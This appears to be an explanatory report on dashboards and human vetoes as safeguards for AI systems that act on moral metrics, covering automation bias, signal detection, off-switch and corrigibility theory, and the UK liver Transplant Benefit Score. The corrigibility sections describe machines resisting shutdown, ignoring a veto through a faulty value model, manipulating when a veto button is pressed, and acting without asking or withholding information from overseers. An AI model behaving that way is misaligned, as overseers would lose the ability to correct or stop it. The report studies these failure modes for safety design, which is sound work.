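# Dashboards and human vetoes as safeguards for AI systems that act on moral metrics

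## Moral metrics, dashboards, vetoes and automation bias

Some AI systems decide, rank or recommend using a number that stands for something morally important, such as the danger a person is in or the years of life a treatment would bring. Hospitals, police forces, welfare offices and technology companies use such systems. A common safeguard is to show a person the numbers on a dashboard and let them veto what the system proposes. The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Aviation psychologists ran most of the early experiments on how people behave in this role. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have since studied what the person needs to be useful.

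The literature has no settled name for these numbers, so this report uses "moral metric" as a working label for a number that a system acts on and that stands for something morally important. For example, a police system may score the danger that a violent partner poses to the person who reported him. A transplant service may rank patients by the years of life each can expect to gain from a donated organ. A welfare office may monitor a fairness gap, such as the difference between two groups in the share of honest claimants whom a fraud model flags.

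In every case the number is a proxy. The danger score is based on what victims told the police, so someone too frightened to talk can be rated safe. Expected years of life are forecast from earlier patients and leave out the quality of those years. A fairness gap can close because the model has started to treat the better-off group as badly as the other one. In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) describe many and perhaps most ethics metrics as mere "proxies" for richer values that are harder to measure, and they think disputes over the underlying concepts may have no resolution. They still find metrics useful because using one forces people to state their standard, and they think ease of measurement or public acceptance can count in a metric's favour alongside accuracy.

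A proposal can therefore be wrong because the system miscalculated the number, or because the number, though correctly calculated, is a poor guide to this case.

### What a dashboard shows

The overseer is the person whom an organisation assigns to watch the system and who can intervene. A dashboard is any display that shows the overseer the system's metrics, proposals or actions, from a wall of charts in a control room to a single score at the top of a case file.

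Some dashboards show one case at a time and others show aggregates, and this choice determines which faults an overseer can see. Waters and colleagues distinguish four figures: the score of a single decision, the total over all decisions, the share of decisions that meet a standard, and the average. If 2% of a system's decisions wrongly deny someone help, the share is the same whether the system handles 1,000 cases a month or 100,000, but the number of people harmed rises from 20 to 2,000. A fairness gap is visible only across many cases, so a caseworker with one applicant's file open cannot see that the model flags people like that applicant twice as often as others. A good average can also hide individual cases that went badly wrong.

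### Forms of veto

A case veto is the power to refuse or change one decision or action, while a system veto is the power to stop, withhold or withdraw the whole system. Either can be used at different times. With a case veto, an official may have to approve each proposal before it takes effect, watch the system at work and interrupt it, or reverse a decision after the affected person complains. With a system veto, a company can decline to release a model, and a hospital can switch off a tool it already uses or withdraw it after an inquiry.

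*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gave a similar list at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. She added that overseers may check every output or only samples, and may do so always or only when an affected person asks. If an office requires prior approval for only a 5% sample of proposals, the other 95% go through with no chance for a human to veto them.

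The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards the live stage as the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore concentrates on that stage. A later reversal can restore a benefit payment with arrears, but it cannot give an organ back to the patient who should have had it.

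*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the Dagstuhl seminar, offers a framework for who holds which veto. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and divides it into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look across many cases and retrain, redesign or restrict the system, for example after a developer notices that a model's performance has drifted. In compliance oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts. The paper's example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order that a model be retrained.

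Case vetoes are mostly in the real-time layer and system vetoes are mostly in the other two. As a result, people who see individual cases usually cannot withdraw the system, while those who can withdraw it mostly see aggregate data. Gaube and colleagues address this by having overseers in one layer raise flags to another. If nobody raises a flag, ten caseworkers can each correct the same error every week while the system keeps producing it.

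### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking independently. The idea comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people who use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it or a quick check would have exposed it. It also leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it.

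*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft by keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watching a map, and pressing buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

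Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's text gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23% of them followed all six, even though gauges on the same screen contradicted the directives.

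In the same experiment, however, the aid improved overall performance. Aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for unaided students. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore fail to look for a system's mistakes even when they believe it makes many.

People who follow a wrong directive may never look at the other evidence, or may look and discount it, and which of these happens matters for the design of dashboards. Skitka tested this with 70 students who chose on paper between a computer's recommendation and a contradicting gauge, with the reliability of each stated. They went with the more reliable source and did not favour the computer, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauge) to +1 (always the computer). She concluded that the error comes from a failure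 to check. That is mildly encouraging, because a designer can put the contradicting evidence beside the proposal. But the students did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time, and a busy overseer may skip the second number.

The obvious remedies did poorly. In a further experiment with 144 students, neither error became less common with a second crew member, the word "Verify" beside each directive, or an instruction that participants must verify every directive. Students who had learned about automation bias itself followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 of six against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Experimenters' attempts to make professional pilots feel accountable had no effect, though Mosier and colleagues found afterwards that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. This correlation may only mean that careful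 pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check more.

Results from students may not carry over to experts, but experts have also been tested. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Writers often confuse complacency with automation bias. A complacent overseer has stopped watching closely because things usually go well. Automation bias is an error of judgement, and an overseer can commit it by reading a wrong recommendation with full attention and acting on it. The two overlap when an inattentive overseer misses a problem the system did not flag. To separate them, Skitka compared identical events with and without the aid. If the students had simply been inattentive, the unaided group would have missed those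 events too. Alberdi et al. (2009) are wary even of the word "over-reliance", because it suggests a single cause and organisations then go straight to more training, which addresses only some of the causes.

The opposite fault is to ignore good advice. An overseer who distrusts the system and overrules it freely will stop some bad proposals and many good ones. If the system is better than the overseer, people end up worse off than with no veto at all. For this reason, the most demanding standard of effective oversight in Gaube and colleagues requires people to intervene when the system is wrong and leave sound outputs alone.

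### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who must pick out faint signals from noise, describes both faults together. Each proposal gives the overseer some impression of trouble, and the overseer refuses it if that impression passes a threshold. Bad proposals tend to give a stronger impression than good ones, but the ranges overlap. Refusing a bad proposal is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and refusing a good one is a false veto.

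The theory separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer tells bad proposals from good ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of trouble the overseer wants before refusing. Let H be the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the overseer stops, and let F be the share of good proposals that the overseer refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

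where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A lower c means a greater readiness to refuse, which is also how *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses it for overseers who review AI recommendations. At d′ = 0, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) puts it, the person cannot tell signal from noise, and might as well refuse by lot.

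An invented example shows the difference. A system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad.

| Overseer | Hits | Misses | False vetoes | Catch rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (d′ = 1, c = 1) | 15 | 35 | 63 | 31% | 92% |
| Urged to refuse more (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 35 | 15 | 293 | 69% | 67% |
| Better at telling good from bad (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 35 | 15 | 63 | 69% | 90% |

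Exhortation by itself only changes the overseer's threshold for a veto. The overseer knows no more about any proposal, so the 20 extra hits come with 230 extra false vetoes. To get the same hits without the extra false vetoes, the overseer has to distinguish good proposals from bad ones more accurately, which takes better evidence, more time per case, or feedback on how earlier cases turned out. Exhortation improves sensitivity only if it makes people investigate, and in Skitka's experiment the instruction to verify did not reduce errors.

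Organisations like to collect the acceptance rate, the share of all proposals that overseers let through, from the system's logs, but it is a poor measure of oversight. In the last column of the table, it is 92% for the overseer who catches 31% of bad proposals and 90% for the one who catches 69%. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were bad, and in ordinary operation nobody notices the misses. Testers therefore insert seeded errors, which are proposals they already know to be wrong. Skitka's six wrong directives served the same purpose. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two people can perform equally well with different AI aids even though one aid has shifted its user's decision threshold, and its experiments found that experts were not immune.

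Reluctance to veto can be reasonable. The best threshold for a veto depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm comes from approving a bad one or vetoing a good one. In the model in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, a person working with an automated classifier should lean towards its verdict, whichever verdict it gives. Relying on a good system is sensible, but it becomes automation bias when the person relies on the system instead of looking at the available evidence.

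Counting hits and false vetoes assumes that someone can say which proposals were bad. That is fairly easy with a missed tumour. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but unfairness is harder to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a hiring tool whose maker defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and ask whether an overseer at the company that uses the tool has to accept that definition. If not, two people could count the same veto differently, one as a hit and the other as a false veto, and neither a catch rate nor a charge of automation bias has a fixed meaning until somebody settles the standard.

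### Five conditions

For a dashboard and a veto to prevent a harm, five things have to be true together:

1. The metric tracks what matters.
2. The display is faithful and sufficient.
3. The overseer recognises a bad proposal.
4. The overseer has the time and the authority to refuse.
5. The refusal takes effect before the harm.

Most of this list has a counterpart in existing work. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask that the overseer have enough control over the system, suitable access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues turn this into practical questions about whether the right information is available, whether people notice and interpret it correctly, and whether they can act. The metric is listed separately because an overseer can do everything else right and still approve a harmful proposal if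 the metric measures the wrong thing. An overseer with an independent view of the case may avoid this mistake, as when a doctor who has examined the patient refuses a proposal that looks good on the dashboard.

A display is faithful if it matches what the system did, and sufficient if it contains what the overseer needs to judge it. A correct risk score with no reasons is faithful but may be insufficient. Sensitivity and automation bias affect whether the overseer recognizes a problem.

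Human authority over an algorithm is often only nominal. Police officers in Durham, in the north of England, had the final say over suspects whom an algorithm had rated for their risk of reoffending, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) they frequently followed the rating. Operators may also avoid overruling a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

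An overseer with every formal power can still fail to prevent harm if they notice the problem too late. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver can brake at any time, but braking only helps if there is enough time to notice the danger and react. The same problem arises with slower harms. A fairness gap may only show up in aggregate data after months of decisions, which have taken effect by then.

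Because all five conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply. If each holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, all five hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This does not assume that the conditions are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier ones. The 90% is an illustrative figure that no one has measured. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so if an overseer recognises 31% of bad proposals, the safeguard can stop at most 31% of them, however good the metric and the display are. For all five conditions to hold 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

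## What a veto is worth in theory

A veto is worth most when the overseer knows exactly how good or bad each proposal is and can stop it in time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this ideal case as a game between a person and a robot that can disable its own off switch. It examines when the robot would have a reason to leave the switch working, and it gives a way to calculate what the person's veto is worth.

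A machine built to achieve a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it will usually do worse at that goal once it is off. Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals give it reasons to resist. Such a system must also not deceive or manipulate its makers, it should repair or report broken safety measures, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities to avoid being fired.

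### The off-switch game

The machine has one action available, and U stands for what that action would be worth to the person. U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The person knows U. The machine's designers have programmed it to make U as large as possible, but it has only a range of possible values for U, with a probability for each. It moves first and has three options:

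1. It can act without asking, which yields U.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then permits the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

A rational person permits the action when U is positive and refuses when U is negative, so deferring to them yields the larger of U and 0. Acting without asking yields U, and switching off yields 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than either, whatever the probabilities.

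Suppose the machine estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. On average, acting yields 4, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields 7. If the machine were certain that the action was worth 10, acting and deferring would both yield 10. Its incentive to defer therefore comes from its uncertainty about U and from the information in the person's answer.

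A veto is useful only if the overseer's answer depends on U. If lightning triggered the off switch, deferring would yield some fraction of U, and the machine could do at least as well by acting when it expects U to be positive and switching off when it does not. The same is true if the overseer refuses proposals without looking at them.

### What an overseer's mistakes cost

Real overseers let some harm through and refuse some good actions. Let G be the expected good, which is the average of U if every harmful case counts as 0. Let L be the expected harm, which is the average size of the harm if every good case counts as 0. Acting freely yields G − L. If the overseer lets through a share m of the harm and refuses a share f of the good, deferring yields (1 − f)G − mL. The difference is the gain from the veto:

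gain = (1 − m)L − fG.

The first term is the harm that the overseer prevents, and the second is the good that the overseer throws away.

In this example, the value of actions follows a bell curve with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2, so about 31% of actions are harmful. For a bell curve, G = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a point and φ is the curve's height there. This gives G = 0.6915 + 2 × 0.3521 = 1.396, and L = G − μ = 0.396. The last three rows of the table are for the overseers from the earlier signal detection example, assuming these overseers notice large harms no more often than small ones.

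| Overseer | Harm stopped (1 − m) | Good refused (f) | Gain over acting freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.396 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | −0.100 |
| Stops little, refuses nothing good | 13.6% | 0% | 0.054 |
| At the start (d′ = 1, c = 1) | 31% | 7% | 0.029 |
| Urged to refuse more (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 31% | −0.157 |
| Better at telling good from bad (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 69% | 7% | 0.180 |

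The 13.6% comes from an experiment in which people approved a coding agent's actions one by one. An overseer who stops that share of the harm gains at most 0.054, and loses all of that gain by refusing more than 3.9% of the good. The overseer who refuses more under pressure stops over twice as much harm as before but still leaves people worse off than having no veto would.

Because m and f are shares of harm and good, they can differ from the catch rate and the false veto rate, which are shares of proposals. An overseer who catches one bad proposal in ten may prevent most of the harm if that proposal would have been catastrophic.

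The room for error also narrows as the system improves. If the mean value of an action were 3 instead of 1, a perfect veto would gain only 0.059. An overseer who stopped 13.6% of the harm could then refuse no more than about 0.3% of the good before the veto became a net loss. If the mean were negative, the machine would stay off unless someone gave permission, and the right comparison would be with 0, the value of leaving it off, instead of with acting freely.

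Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake. The overseer permits an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures unreliability. With the bell curve above, an overseer with β = 1 permits an action worth −2 about 12% of the time, and the gain from the veto is 0.21. At β = 2 the overseer permits it 27% of the time and the gain is zero. For any bell curve with a positive mean, the gain disappears at β = σ²/(2μ), so when a machine has better grounds for confidence, asking is worthwhile only if the overseer is more reliable. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch.

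A perfect veto also adds less value when the machine is more confident. With a mean of 1, the veto adds 0.396 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. Designers could make the machine more deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty, but it would then choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss in value from exaggerating grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

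The game is a simplified model with one person and one decision. It assumes that switching off always yields 0, although stopping a machine halfway through a task can do damage. It also assumes that asking the person carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, a machine whose belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would act without asking even a perfect overseer. Finally, the machine can learn about U only from the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the restrictions on the machine's beliefs and the person's errors, and shows that five statistics determine what the machine does.

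The game also assumes that U has a true value and that the person knows it. Without an agreed standard, as in the earlier hiring-tool example, G and L have no agreed values either.

### When the overseer cannot see everything

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows, and lets each side see only part of the situation. The person is still rational and the machine still shares the person's goal, but the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff sometimes has the machine act without asking.

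In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files on a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The machine has either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0 to do the job. All four combinations are equally likely. The person sees only the version, and the machine sees only the type of code. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and the payoff from not running it is 0.

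| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the code's average payoff is (3 − 5)/2 = −1. On version 2.0 the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person permits the code. Refusing has a payoff of 0, so the average over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

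Now suppose the machine runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The person answers as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The gain comes from version 1.0, where a person who cannot see the type of code would veto legacy code that works. The machine avoids this mistake by acting alone, but the person loses all say over legacy code, including on version 2.0, where that code fails.

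Full communication would remove the problem. If the machine reported the type of code, the person could permit the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the machine can convey everything it observes, always deferring to the person is an optimal strategy. This supports showing the overseer all the evidence relevant to a proposal, although the proof assumes the person can absorb it all.

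A small improvement in communication can instead make the machine defer less. In another of the paper's examples, the machine makes one of three observations. If it can send no messages, its best strategy is always to defer, for an average payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, it can tell the person which of the two riskier observations it has made, act alone on the third, and earn 9.75. With three messages, it can report exactly which observation it made and always defer again. The example as printed doesn't quite prove the claim, because with two messages the machine can also earn 9.75 by using one message for two of the observations and always deferring. Raising one of the example's payoffs by half breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the claim holds.

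Telling the person more can also make the machine defer less. Consider a variant of the file game with three versions of the operating system. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks. When the person sees the whole number, the machine stops asking about one of the two types of code. The average payoff still rises, from 1 to 4/3.

Extra information can lower the payoff when the person does not consider why the machine is asking. In one example, giving such a person a more detailed view cuts the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. The better-informed person refuses whenever the situation looks bad on average, although the machine could have screened out the bad cases itself. Garber and colleagues point out that a machine could then have an incentive to give the person the less informative view. A designer therefore cannot assume that adding an accurate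 figure to a dashboard will improve decisions.

A machine that bypasses the person only when this raises the shared payoff may still not be doing what the person wants because, as Garber and colleagues argue, the payoff in the model may leave out part of what people care about. This is a serious concern with moral metrics, which can become poor measures of what they stand for when a system optimises them. Their examples show that a machine can have an incentive to bypass the person, but not how often such incentives arise in practice.

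### When the machine's model of values is wrong

The main objection to the off-switch game is that its result depends on the machine having a sound model of human values. A machine can be uncertain about those values and still rule out the correct answer. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about which drug to use, and shutting down is a mistake under every possibility it considers.

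*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from the person's behaviour. In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ.

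In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person says. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since no case yields more than 2, the person loses on average with any strategy. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that continuing is worth more than obeying. In the veto formula, the machine sets L to zero, so it treats every refusal as a false veto.

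This objection matters for machines that choose their own actions and could avoid or ignore an overseer. A risk score on a caseworker's screen cannot act without the caseworker, so the objection matters little there.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case where the machine's model is wrong to future work, and advised designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. Carey replies that a machine cannot feasibly reason over every possible set of values, so designers will have to take shortcuts, any of which may contain the error. Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a machine could instead obey for a trial period, check whether its model predicts the person's instructions, and defer permanently if it does not. This check catches many faults, but Carey describes a machine that treats two different actions as the same. Its predictions look perfect during the trial, and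 afterwards it keeps choosing the worse action.

Even a machine without such faults cannot always be certain of a person's goal from watching what they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a person whose action is the best choice under both their real goal and a different one. Even if the person never makes a mistake, the machine cannot be certain from that action which goal is the real one.

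Designers can also hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown command, whatever its own judgement. In Carey's example, this restores an average payoff of 0.9, because the person can ask for the safe option and shut the machine down if it disobeys. The protection fails again if the machine can find a course of action that prevents the command from reaching it.

Another approach, utility indifference, tries to remove the machine's motive for interfering with the veto. Designers add a correction to the machine's score so that the machine expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the veto button. Soares and colleagues found two faults in this. The machine would not accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that new systems it builds also obey the button. It can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the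 machine on heads and 0 on tails, so the machine expects 5 if it just watches. Suppose it can build an arm that presses the button on tails. When the button is pressed, the correction credits the machine with what it would expect if the button were left unpressed. With the arm in place, that happens only on heads, so the machine gets 10 on tails as well and therefore builds the arm.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or damage it. Carey thought such a system feasible but did not design one. Nayebi (2026) also treats corrigibility as a goal in its own right, so that designers would not have to specify all human values before relying on an off switch.

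## A life-years score for liver transplants in the United Kingdom

The person in the off-switch game knows what each action is worth. But a transplant surgeon offered a liver knows a lot about the patient it is for and very little about the patients in other hospitals who could have had it instead. Since 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a formula to compare most adults on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, calls this formula the Transplant Benefit Score.

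Before 2018, a liver usually went first to the transplant centre in the donor's region, and the centre chose a patient according to need. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by how much each would benefit. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths among people waiting.

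### How the score works

When a liver from a brain-dead donor becomes available, a computer makes two predictions for each patient with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's. One is how long the patient would live with this particular liver, and the other is how long the patient would live without a transplant. Both predictions stop at five years. The score is the difference:

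score = expected days alive within five years with this liver − expected days alive within five years on the waiting list.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Five years contain 1,826 days, so no score can be higher than that.

The current allocation policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 inputs about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient inputs include age, type of liver disease, blood test results and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of their tumours. The donor inputs include age, cause of death and diabetes.

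NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains how statisticians built the predictions. The original waiting-list model used data on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the transplant model used data on 3,484 transplants from the same years. Survival on the waiting list is harder to estimate than survival after a transplant, because patients drop out of the waiting-list data when they get a transplant. Doctors in those years tended to choose the sickest patients for transplants, so looking only at those left on the list made waiting seem safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to patients who stayed on the list when similar patients had received transplants. Few people wait longer than two years, so the data become sparse well before the five-year limit.

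Some livers bypass the score. Super-urgent patients, who will not live long without a transplant, come first. A liver that reaches the ordinary adult list has a 10% chance of going to someone with a "variant syndrome", such as intractable itching, chosen by waiting time. If the donor was declared dead after their heart stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which picks the patient itself.

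### What the five-year limit leaves out

The score does not count years gained beyond the fifth. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant, capped at five years, is about four and a half years for most groups. The score is intended to measure benefit, but Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that it mostly reflects need, meaning how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

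In this invented example, two patients could use the same liver, and we know exactly how long each would live. Anna is 30 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 years with one. Brian is 64 and would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one.

| Years counted | Anna's gain | Brian's gain | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Brian |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | Brian |
| 14 | 11 | 11 | Tie |
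| 20 | 17 | 11 | Anna |
| No limit | 32 | 11 | Anna |

With a five-year limit, Brian comes first, although the transplant would give Anna 21 more years than it would give him. With a ten-year limit, he is still two years ahead, because both would still be alive ten years after a transplant. Anna comes first only when the limit passes 14 years. Real predictions are probabilities, so the order would change more gradually, but a modest extension might still do little for younger patients.

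Ranking by lifetime gain would not always save the most life either. Anna can wait three years for another liver and Brian only one, so if a second liver arrives in two years, giving Brian the first saves them both. The score contains no estimate of whether a second liver will arrive.

According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. A patient group objected through official channels in 2015, three years before the launch. It warned that the cap would underestimate how much younger people would benefit, and that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else.

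### Evidence on age

The most detailed evidence is a modelling study that Attia's team published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. The team calculated scores for 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh whose disease was severe enough for the waiting list, and used synthetic data to fill in missing inputs. The table gives the medians for two age groups. UKELD is a standard British measure of the severity of liver disease.

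| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

At the same disease severity, the older group's median score was almost twice the younger group's. Their predicted survival differed by only 26 days with a transplant, but by 598 days without one. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely even when their disease was too mild to meet the usual threshold for joining the list (a UKELD of 49), while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. In the same analysis, the American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise patients by age.

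The cap explains why the score omits the decades a young person might gain, but not why the model predicts that younger people with equally severe disease will survive so much longer without a transplant. That prediction may be right, but Attia's team warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the model's predictions inaccurate. The study also shows only how the formula scores patients, not who received livers.

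Waiting times also became less favourable to younger patients. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than people over 60 before the scheme began, and that the gap later grew to 156 days.

The *Financial Times* investigated the scheme in November 2023. Narayanan and colleagues recount its story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors did not know even basic facts about the score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. But the modelling study suggests that some younger patients could if their disease was severe enough.

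### The error about liver cancer

Patients with liver cancer did badly under the original score for a different reason. Attia, Rowe and Harrison drew attention to the problem in a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so patients with cancer rarely received livers through score-based allocation in its first three years.

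The statisticians had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Each model could look reasonable alone, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both. According to a comment under the essay, defenders of the score replied in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after early transplants because the cancer returns. Stable livers might explain some of the difference, but the risk of the cancer returning belongs in the separate prediction of survival after a transplant.

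NHSBT's monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which has the power to change the scheme, agreed to have a working group re-examine the estimates. New estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, almost three years later. The committee had aggregate figures and a way to raise the problem with that group, but the old score continued to rank patients for most of that time.

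### Deaths on the waiting list

NHSBT defends the score mainly by pointing to lives saved. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after a transplant did not worsen.

Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults who joined the ordinary list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since the launch, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so at least one year was worse than any of those three. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12% to 14% before the launch and has been 9% to 14% since. The pandemic disrupted transplants during the later period.

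It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the score. The scheme introduced the score and replaced regional sharing with national sharing on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or a better estimate of need, explains the fall in deaths.

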